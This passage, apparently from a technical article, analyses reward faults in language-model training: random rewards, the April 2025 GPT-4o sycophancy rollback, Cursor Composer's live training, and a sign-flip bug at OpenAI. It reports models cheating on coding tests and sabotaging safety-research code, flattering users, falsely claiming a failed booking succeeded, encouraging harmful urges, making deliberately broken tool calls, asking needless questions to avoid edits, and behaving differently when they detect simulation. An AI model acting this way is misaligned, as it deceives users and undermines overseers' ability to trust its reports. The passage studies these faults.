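| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, both versions trained on identical answers with identical rewards, yet the later one gained more, so the number of wrong answers that happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had skills it did not use reliably, and that random updates sometimes made them easier to use.

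In another of their tests, the questions were strings of random tokens. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem, one run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The improvement seems to have required a cue that made the model respond as it would to a maths problem, even though there was nothing to solve.

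The averages in the table are much smaller than the best results because random rewards moved the later version a long way in a few runs and far less in most others. The theory for a J of zero partly explains this, since it allows individual runs to drift widely. But it also predicts that the drift will average out, and here the average was positive. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score also uses information about right answers that the rewards did not contain, so the top scores exaggerate what random rewards can do alone.

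The formula also fails in Zhu and Kang's experiments. A completely wrong answer key rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is below zero and the model should get worse. Egashira and colleagues write that training collapsed when the key contained random answers, but that when the wrong answers came from another language model, the trained model still improved, though less than with a correct key. Plausible wrong answers may still have rewarded sensible methods and a clear format.

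Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. The explanations could be true together, and different ones may apply to different models. The practical lesson is to compare any new reward with random rewards, on more than one family of models and on problems published after the models were trained. Without that comparison, a developer could credit the reward for an improvement that almost any training would have produced.

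### Effects beyond the training task

Wrong rewards can also damage abilities that the training was not meant to change. According to the survey, Cai and colleagues found that training Llama-3.2-3B on noisy maths rewards without any correction lowered its score on a test of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

A model can learn to cheat from another model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which involved cheating on the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance stalled instead.

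In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how far such a habit can spread. The researchers first trained a model on documents that described ways to fool coding tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that means success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training, chosen because these tricks worked on them. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, sometimes trying to sabotage code meant for safety research. Because the researchers had taught the model the tricks beforehand, the study doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

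Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained on tasks that used software tools. Telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers think the model had previously learned to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, and that the new instruction weakened this association.

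## GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them far too readily. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported in its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

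OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and users' comments had made the problem clear. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

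### How a second reward can change the winner

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer training data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the rewards or their weights, so this example of how the process might work uses invented numbers. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The model writes a candid answer that points out the main flaw and a flattering one that calls the plan brilliant.

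| Reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs reward alone | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 70% main, 30% thumbs | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% main, 40% thumbs | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the total weight. Developers can cause this without lowering the main reward's weight. If they keep that weight at 1 and add the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.6, the candid answer totals 1.10 and the flattering one 1.14.

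Changes that look harmless in separate tests can also fail in combination. With 30% of the weight on thumbs ratings, the candid answer still leads by 0.02. A second change that adds 0.03 to the flattering answer's score then puts that answer ahead, though the same change would not alter the ranking under the main reward alone. OpenAI says that each part of the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

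Even a narrow lead can have a large effect on training. OpenAI does not name the algorithm in its posts, but if it used GRPO and these two answers formed a group, dividing by the standard deviation would turn a lead of any size into advantages of +1 and −1.

### Other possible causes

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so the incident alone can't show how much the thumbs reward contributed, and no published experiment has repeated the training with and without that reward.

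It isn't clear how new the signal was. In its first post, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as one of the things it uses to teach its models, but in the second it says the update introduced them as an additional reward. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the company had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

Memory may also have played a part. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a later study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), makes a role for memory more plausible. It tested 14 models on messages designed to invite sycophantic agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The test involved no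 training and changed only the text given to the finished models.

### Do people reward agreement?

The thumbs-up explanation works only if users at least sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer.

More recent experiments let people talk to the models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, randomly assigning each person to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version. Participants rated the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But it also left them more convinced that they had been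 right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the study in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. They also report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

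Other evidence suggests a weaker preference for agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between answers and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's comparisons, 8.6 in votes on the public website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage on Chatbot Arena and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Thumbs ratings probably resemble the Chatbot Arena votes more closely, since both come from ordinary users without annotation guidelines.

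Making a chatbot more sycophantic can make people like it less. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 participants a series of choices, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot already favoured arguments for each person's initial leaning, yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Added sycophancy weakened this effect, but people who talked to the more sycophantic version still didn't end up closer to their initial leanings than those who decided alone.

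Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, two told to be sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. About 400 people were each assigned one version to discuss policy or improve an email with. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one, but the human participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

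These results are consistent if people like validation only up to a point. Cheng's group compared sycophantic responses with non-sycophantic ones, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann made an already sycophantic chatbot more so. Thumbs ratings could then reward mild flattery over candour without rewarding the extreme behaviour of April 2025. Training could still produce that behaviour if a reward model extrapolated from mild flattery to extreme flattery. Whether this happened at OpenAI is unknown.

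### Training on approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest public experiment to OpenAI's update. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and about one answer in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive a heart, counting every answer without a heart as a negative. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of this reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

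Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users, whom Meta had assigned at random.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also learned to end conversations. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, because people often used a heart to close a pleasant chat. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The reward model also tended to penalize justified refusals, which users seldom like.

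Han and colleagues showed that adding a small reward for approval can change a large model's manner and lower its helpfulness score, even while other rewards stay in place. They did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the April fault.

Simulated users let researchers study more dangerous behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

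In another setting, simulated users talked about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from what they wrote about themselves and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour would barely affect an average across all users. The researchers chose how the simulated users would react, so the study can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for this.

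### Ratings that come too soon

A thumbs-up given within seconds records how an answer feels. Someone who asks whether to quit a job to pursue a business idea can rate the reply immediately, but may not learn for a year whether the advice was good. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In advertising, the company can correct the label when the missing sale eventually reaches the log. A thumbs rating looks complete from the start, and if the advice turns out badly, the user has little reason to find the old conversation and change the rating. Waiting longer before training would therefore not fix the error.

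Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying the rating in *RLHS*. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot that had the details of three products, which the customer did not have. A larger language model played the customer and compared conversations. It did this immediately for one version. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution the customer wanted.

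Two hundred people then used the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and could then return the product. The researchers calculated each choice's true value on a scale from 1 for the cheapest suitable product, through 0 for buying nothing, to −1 for an unsuitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
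|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to exaggerate. In one example, it claimed two products had a feature that neither had. In the training runs the researchers tracked, satisfaction rose steadily while true value fell.

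A simulated outcome can be wrong, but the chatbot can't use persuasion to make the prediction more favorable, because the simulator's input doesn't include the conversation. The method suits purchases with a clear requirement. Simulating how a career change or a reconciliation will turn out would be much harder.

### Why the checks passed the update

Before release, OpenAI evaluated the update offline on maths, coding, chat and other areas. The results generally looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made this work part of the launch process. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, but the updated model was harming users who had asked for ordinary advice.

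The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Testing on new users doesn't solve this problem, because they are likely to share the preferences of the users whose ratings trained the model. Such a test may also reveal little about which model is better. In Liang's shopping experiment, people who hadn't yet learned the outcome rated the worse chatbot slightly higher, by only 0.05 points.

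Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable and the users in the trial seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

A standard sycophancy test might not have been enough either. Williams and colleagues ran two existing tests on their manipulative models and often found no change from before training. Mixing safety data into the training improved the models' scores on such tests, but they still encouraged harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data also had mixed results. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the reservation but began to talk users out of travelling.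 Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs on the kinds of conversations used in training, where the learned behaviour is most likely to appear.

### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback, and to let volunteers try some models before release. It has not published how it measures long-term satisfaction or how much weight it now gives to thumbs ratings.

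For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and made the scores part of the training reward to discourage it, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

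The comparison is with the GPT-4o version in use that summer, not the one withdrawn in April, so it doesn't measure the company's progress since the incident. The system card also doesn't specify whether the same grader supplied the training reward and scored the tests. If so, any kind of flattery that this grader misses would have gone unpenalized in training and undetected in the tests.

OpenAI has since widened its launch tests. In October 2025, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it reported that the new default model did slightly worse on this evaluation than the October version. Emotional reliance is a different problem from sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for either before the April update.

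Independent tests suggest that sycophancy remains common. In Naveed and Fain's study, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view on questions about language research 71.7% of the time without special instructions and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models.

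## Cursor's coding assistant, retrained every five hours

OpenAI released its thumbs-up reward in one large update, whereas Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, continuously trains its model on customers' reactions and can release a new version several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this process and two loopholes the model learned to use.

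The model, Composer, receives requests such as "fix this bug". It carries them out by making *tool calls*, which are written instructions, in a fixed format, for the editor to read a file, run a command or change code. A call is invalid if the format is wrong or the tool doesn't exist.

### One cycle

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users who let the editor choose a model for them.
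2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards.
4. The training program uses the rewards to update all of the model's parameters.
5. The company tests the updated model, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks that Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says come from its own engineers' coding sessions.
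6. If the tests show no significant decline, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues argue that a simulation can copy a programmer's computer much better than it can copy the programmer. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training can't replace simulation entirely, because people stop using a bad model and then give it no feedback.

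In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training raised the rate at which edits stayed in users' code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. All the results for Composer's live training come from Cursor, which published them without sample sizes or margins of error.

Cassano declined to describe the reward. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor judges quality when it tests the software around the model. Cursor checks at fixed intervals how much of the assistant's code remains, and a language model reads the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. If the training reward uses the same signals, the A/B test will miss the same problems as the reward, as OpenAI's did.

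Code can also survive because nobody has checked it. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers, and only 48% said they always check AI-written code before committing it, according to a sponsored notice in ByteByteGo's *How Cursor Shipped its Coding Agent to Production*.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor first used live training for Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the policy gradient assumes on-policy data, so the company has to release each new version to users before making the next update. This took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

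Composer's five-hour cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for wanting this. First, user feedback is so noisy that training already needs large batches, and stale data would make learning even harder, as well as risking the collapse seen in the maths experiments. Second, stale data makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. Suppose users of Monday's version prefer shorter replies. If the company makes ten updates from Monday's data, the replies may become too short by the fourth, but the remaining six will keep shortening them because the data contains no complaints about replies that short.

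Cassano says the live loop is inefficient because the training machines sit idle for a long time waiting for data, whereas Cursor's simulated training runs asynchronously.

### Broken tool calls

Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no negative reward.

Cursor hasn't published its reward values, but simple ones show the incentive. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. If a valid attempt fails with probability f, its average reward is

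$$(1-f) - f = 1 - 2f$$

This is below zero whenever f is greater than one half, so on those tasks breaking the call pays better than trying.

| Chance that a valid attempt fails | Average reward for trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

Training can favour an action that never receives a reward, because the probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to 100%. The discarded attempts do not change the model, but the remaining ones do. Suppose that on some kind of hard task the model makes a valid call 90% of the time and a broken one 10% of the time. Most of the valid attempts fail, and each failure makes valid calls less likely. If their probability falls to 88%, the probability of a broken call rises to 12%, although the training data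 has never included one.

On easy tasks, valid attempts mostly succeed, so the same process makes broken calls rarer. The model therefore breaks calls mainly on tasks it would probably have failed. Jackson and colleagues write that it did so deliberately, but the arithmetic explains this pattern without any intention.

GRPO would weaken this effect in simulated training. If the model tries one task 16 times and the software removes the broken attempts before calculating the average, the advantages of the remaining attempts add up to zero, so any probability the failed ones lose goes, on average, to the successful ones. But in the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs Composer during training, points out that a live request produces only one attempt. There is therefore no group of attempts at the same task to compare it with.

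Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. Breaking a call is then never better than trying the task, however hard the task is (last column of the table).

Another way of handling a broken call is to send the model an error message and let it continue. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a project that trains models to search for information, tried this in early versions. After about 40 training steps, small models such as Qwen3-4B often began producing many malformed calls, which crashed the training.

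### Discarding answers that run too long

Developers outside Cursor have created a similar loophole with long answers. Training software cuts off any answer that reaches a maximum length, and usually penalizes it. *DAPO* (2025) warned that this could punish sound reasoning merely for being long, and tried excluding cut-off answers from the update. But the model is then no longer penalized for running over the limit, and it can still earn a reward for a long answer that finishes just within it.

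The results partly fit this explanation. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, found that the more cut-off answers the researchers excluded, the faster outputs grew towards the length limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which trained a model in stages with rising limits, keeping the penalty in the last stage gave shorter answers and better results. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that negative advantages for cut-off answers made the model use fewer tokens. But the effect depends on the set-up, as *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that exclusion lengthened answers with a 20,000-token limit and shortened them with an 8,000-token limit.

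Exclusion can also leave too little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers were long enough to reach the limit. Excluding them removed most of the batch, and learning stalled for no reason visible in the loss, the error measure that developers usually watch. Raising the limit fixed the problem. Cursor tested exclusion at small scale for Composer 2, saw no benefit and decided against it, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

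### Questions instead of edits

In the second fault, Composer learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions, which are valid behaviour. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so it could avoid losing reward for a bad edit by writing no code. Some questions are useful, since programmers often leave out details, but this reward gave the model a reason to ask even when the request was clear.

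Cursor had deliberately given Tab a reward of zero for showing nothing. In the simplified reward it published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p exceeds 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Showing nothing does little harm when the user hasn't requested a suggestion, but someone who asks Composer for a change gets nothing useful from a needless question.

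Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they hadn't intervened. They blame a quirk in the reward that kept the incentive from ever reversing, but don't say what it was. Such a decline could come from an ordinary design in which the training program subtracts the average reward of recent edits from each edit's reward and gives questions no score. If five equally common kinds of task earn average rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the overall average is 0.5, so training discourages edits on the two hardest kinds. Once those edits disappear, the average rises to 0.7, and training discourages edits on tasks that earn 0.5. When those disappear too, the average rises to 0.8, which puts tasks that earn 0.7 below average.

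Measuring the share of edits that users keep would not reveal the problem. If the model makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%, users keep 80 of the 100. If it stops making the risky edits, the share that users keep rises from 80% to 90%, but users lose the 8 risky edits they would have kept. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's gain of 2.28%, but that figure should be reported with the number of edits.

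Cursor noticed the decline because it was monitoring how often the model edited code. It then changed the reward, which stabilized the rate, but it hasn't published the new formula.

Both faults are cases of selective feedback, because the model's choice of action determined whether it could be penalized. Cursor had been discarding the records of broken calls, so it could fix that fault by keeping them. When the model asks a question instead of editing, there is no code to judge, so Cursor had to change how the reward treated that choice.

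### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues say that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but makes the exploits harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, which exposes the exploit much as a bug report would.

Simulated training has loopholes that live use would lack. In one kind of exercise, Cursor deletes a feature from a program and trains the model to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. When a customer wants a new feature, there is no deleted version for the model to find. Cassano also reports that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behaves differently there.

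But the claim holds only if the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves. Composer learned both of its bad habits from real users. Their annoyance at a broken call could not affect training, because Cursor discarded the example, and the reward didn't penalize needless questions. Users may also fail to notice bad code, or may like the fault, as many of ChatGPT's users apparently did before April 2025. In the one case where Cursor says how it found the problem, it did so through its own monitoring.

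Short cycles can also spread a mistake quickly: with an update every five hours, a fault that goes unnoticed for a week can pass through 33 updates. Cursor hasn't said how long either of its faults lasted. The tests before each release offer some protection, but they can miss a small change each time. If each version edits 1% less often than the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, but after 20 versions, or about four days, the rate has fallen by 18%.

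Broken calls would be hard to detect with a test that counts correct solutions. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 hard tasks, breaking the call on all of them would lose only about 10 successes. Cursor also tests for over-eager editing by checking whether the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question, but a model that never edited anything would pass. Short cycles do let the company release a fix within hours of finding a problem.

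There is little independent evidence to support Cursor's optimism. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, training on live feedback raised approval but lowered the helpfulness score, which supports the warning about the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes another live loop for code suggestions, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. If a programmer takes 12 seconds to read a good suggestion, the loop wrongly records a rejection. Composer's benchmark scores can't show whether live training helps, because they don't separate its effect from that of the much larger simulated runs.

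It is also unclear how much Cursor still uses live training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a later model that the company trained with SpaceXAI, mentions trillions of tokens of Cursor data but describes reinforcement learning only in constructed environments. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November.

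### When a task takes hours

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected future assistants to work alone for a few hours at a time before returning to the user. The user would then judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit, which should make each judgement more informative, but there would be far fewer judgements. An assistant that finishes a task every ten minutes can collect 30 judgements in five hours, while one that spends five hours on a single task collects one.

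Long tasks also conflict with the five-hour cycle. One user quoted by Cursor described a task that ran for 52 hours. If the company released a new version every five hours, feedback from that task would be about a model ten updates old. Cassano expects Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the cycle, although at the time of the interview the company was still trying to shorten it.

The other difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which of many actions caused the result. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a 500-line script with ten tool calls and gets everything right except one call to a tool that doesn't exist. The whole session receives a zero, so the update discourages the nine good calls along with the bad one. Over many sessions, the model should become more likely to make the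 good calls again, because they also appear in successful attempts, but this takes a lot of data, and long tasks provide less of it.

The update can also slightly encourage a mistake, because the session still earns a good reward if the model gets an error message, picks another tool and finishes the job. Cursor notes that one error among hundreds of calls has very little effect on the final reward.

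### Feedback on a single step

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added feedback at the point where the model makes a mistake. Suppose the model calls an unavailable tool halfway through a long task. The training program inserts a hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, just before the message containing that call. It then calculates the model's next-token probabilities with and without the hint. The hint makes the unavailable tool less likely and a suitable replacement more likely.

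The version with the hint serves as the teacher and the version without it as the student. Training adds a KL-divergence penalty that moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that message only. If the model chose the missing tool 40% of the time without the hint and 2% of the time with it, the update would push the 40% down towards 2%, so the model learns to avoid the tool even without the hint. The rest of the session still gets its ordinary reward. Cursor used this method for tool calls, coding style and the way the model communicates.

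This method could correct a broken call even if the final reward didn't reflect it. But a person or program must first recognize the mistake and choose a suitable hint. A program can easily detect a missing tool, but judging whether a clarifying question was necessary is much harder. A wrong hint would train the model to do the wrong thing at the step it targets. Cursor hasn't published a comparison of Composer 2.5 with and without the method, so its contribution to the model's improvement is unknown.

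## Faults in reward code at OpenAI and Anthropic

Cursor's model found loopholes in rules that worked as written, but a programming mistake can also corrupt a reward. How long the mistake lasts depends largely on whether the damage shows in the model's outputs. In 2019, a reversed sign in OpenAI's code ruined a model so visibly that the fault lasted for only one training run. A fault at Anthropic that showed graders text they were not meant to score affected three models.

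### A flipped sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project that trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. Human raters saw four short continuations of each passage and picked the most positive and happy one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 was then trained to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. When the code was correct, training with only 5,000 comparisons produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

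Training maximized this quantity:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the current model gives the continuation, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the weight of the second term, the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The raters judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. When they trained a model on an automatic sentiment score without the penalty, it wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily".

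Then someone reorganized the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. They don't print the faulty formula. Simply negating both terms of R would reward the model for moving away from natural language, which doesn't match what happened. The reported behaviour fits a bug that negated R as a whole and then reversed the penalty once more, which turned it back into a penalty:

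$$\text{whole reward negated:} \quad -r + \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

$$\text{penalty reversed as well:} \quad -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the original model continues a passage cheerfully 30% of the time, neutrally 69% of the time, offensively 1% of the time, and with a string of gibberish once in a billion attempts. The reward model scores these four continuations 1, 0, −4 and 0, and β is 0.5. The table shows what a model would earn by always writing the same one.

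| The model always writes | Intended reward | Whole reward negated | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful text | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Neutral text | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Offensive text | −6.3 | +6.3 | +1.7 |
| Gibberish | −10.4 | +10.4 | −10.4 |

The intended reward favours cheerful text. If the code negates the whole reward, including the penalty, gibberish scores highest, because the model has made it a billion times more probable and now gets a bonus for that change. If the penalty keeps its sign, it lowers the score of gibberish as much as before, and the offensive text scores highest. Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the best possible policy under the intended reward, which multiplies the original model's probability for each text by exp(r/β). Reversing only the sign of r changes the factor to exp(−r/β), so the model keeps the original's fluency but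 shifts towards whatever the raters liked least.

### What the raters saw

Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and not to choose it even if it was cheerful. With the sign of the reward reversed, such content scored highest. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

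The raters' judgments were correct and reached the training program accurately, but the program then counted them in the wrong direction, as if they came from a grader with a strongly negative J. More careful ratings would therefore only have helped the model produce worse text.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker signal for the line to stop, would have let a rater halt the training. This would have worked only if raters were seeing the model's new outputs during the run. In runs that collected ratings continuously, the project also asked raters to compare continuations from the current model with some from the original, to track progress. If the faulty run included these comparisons, raters would have rejected the current model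 almost every time, and the results would have shown the failure hours before anyone looked at them. The rating task itself gave raters no way to raise an alarm, because they could only pick the best of four continuations, not record that all four were unacceptable.

Another problem in the same project was much harder to see. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and it learned to copy. It took 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries straight from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and they admit that they failed to detect and penalize this. Each summary looked reasonable, and most were accurate (29 of 30 for news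 and 26 of 30 for Reddit when the researchers checked). The pattern became clear only when they counted copied sentences across many summaries.

### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

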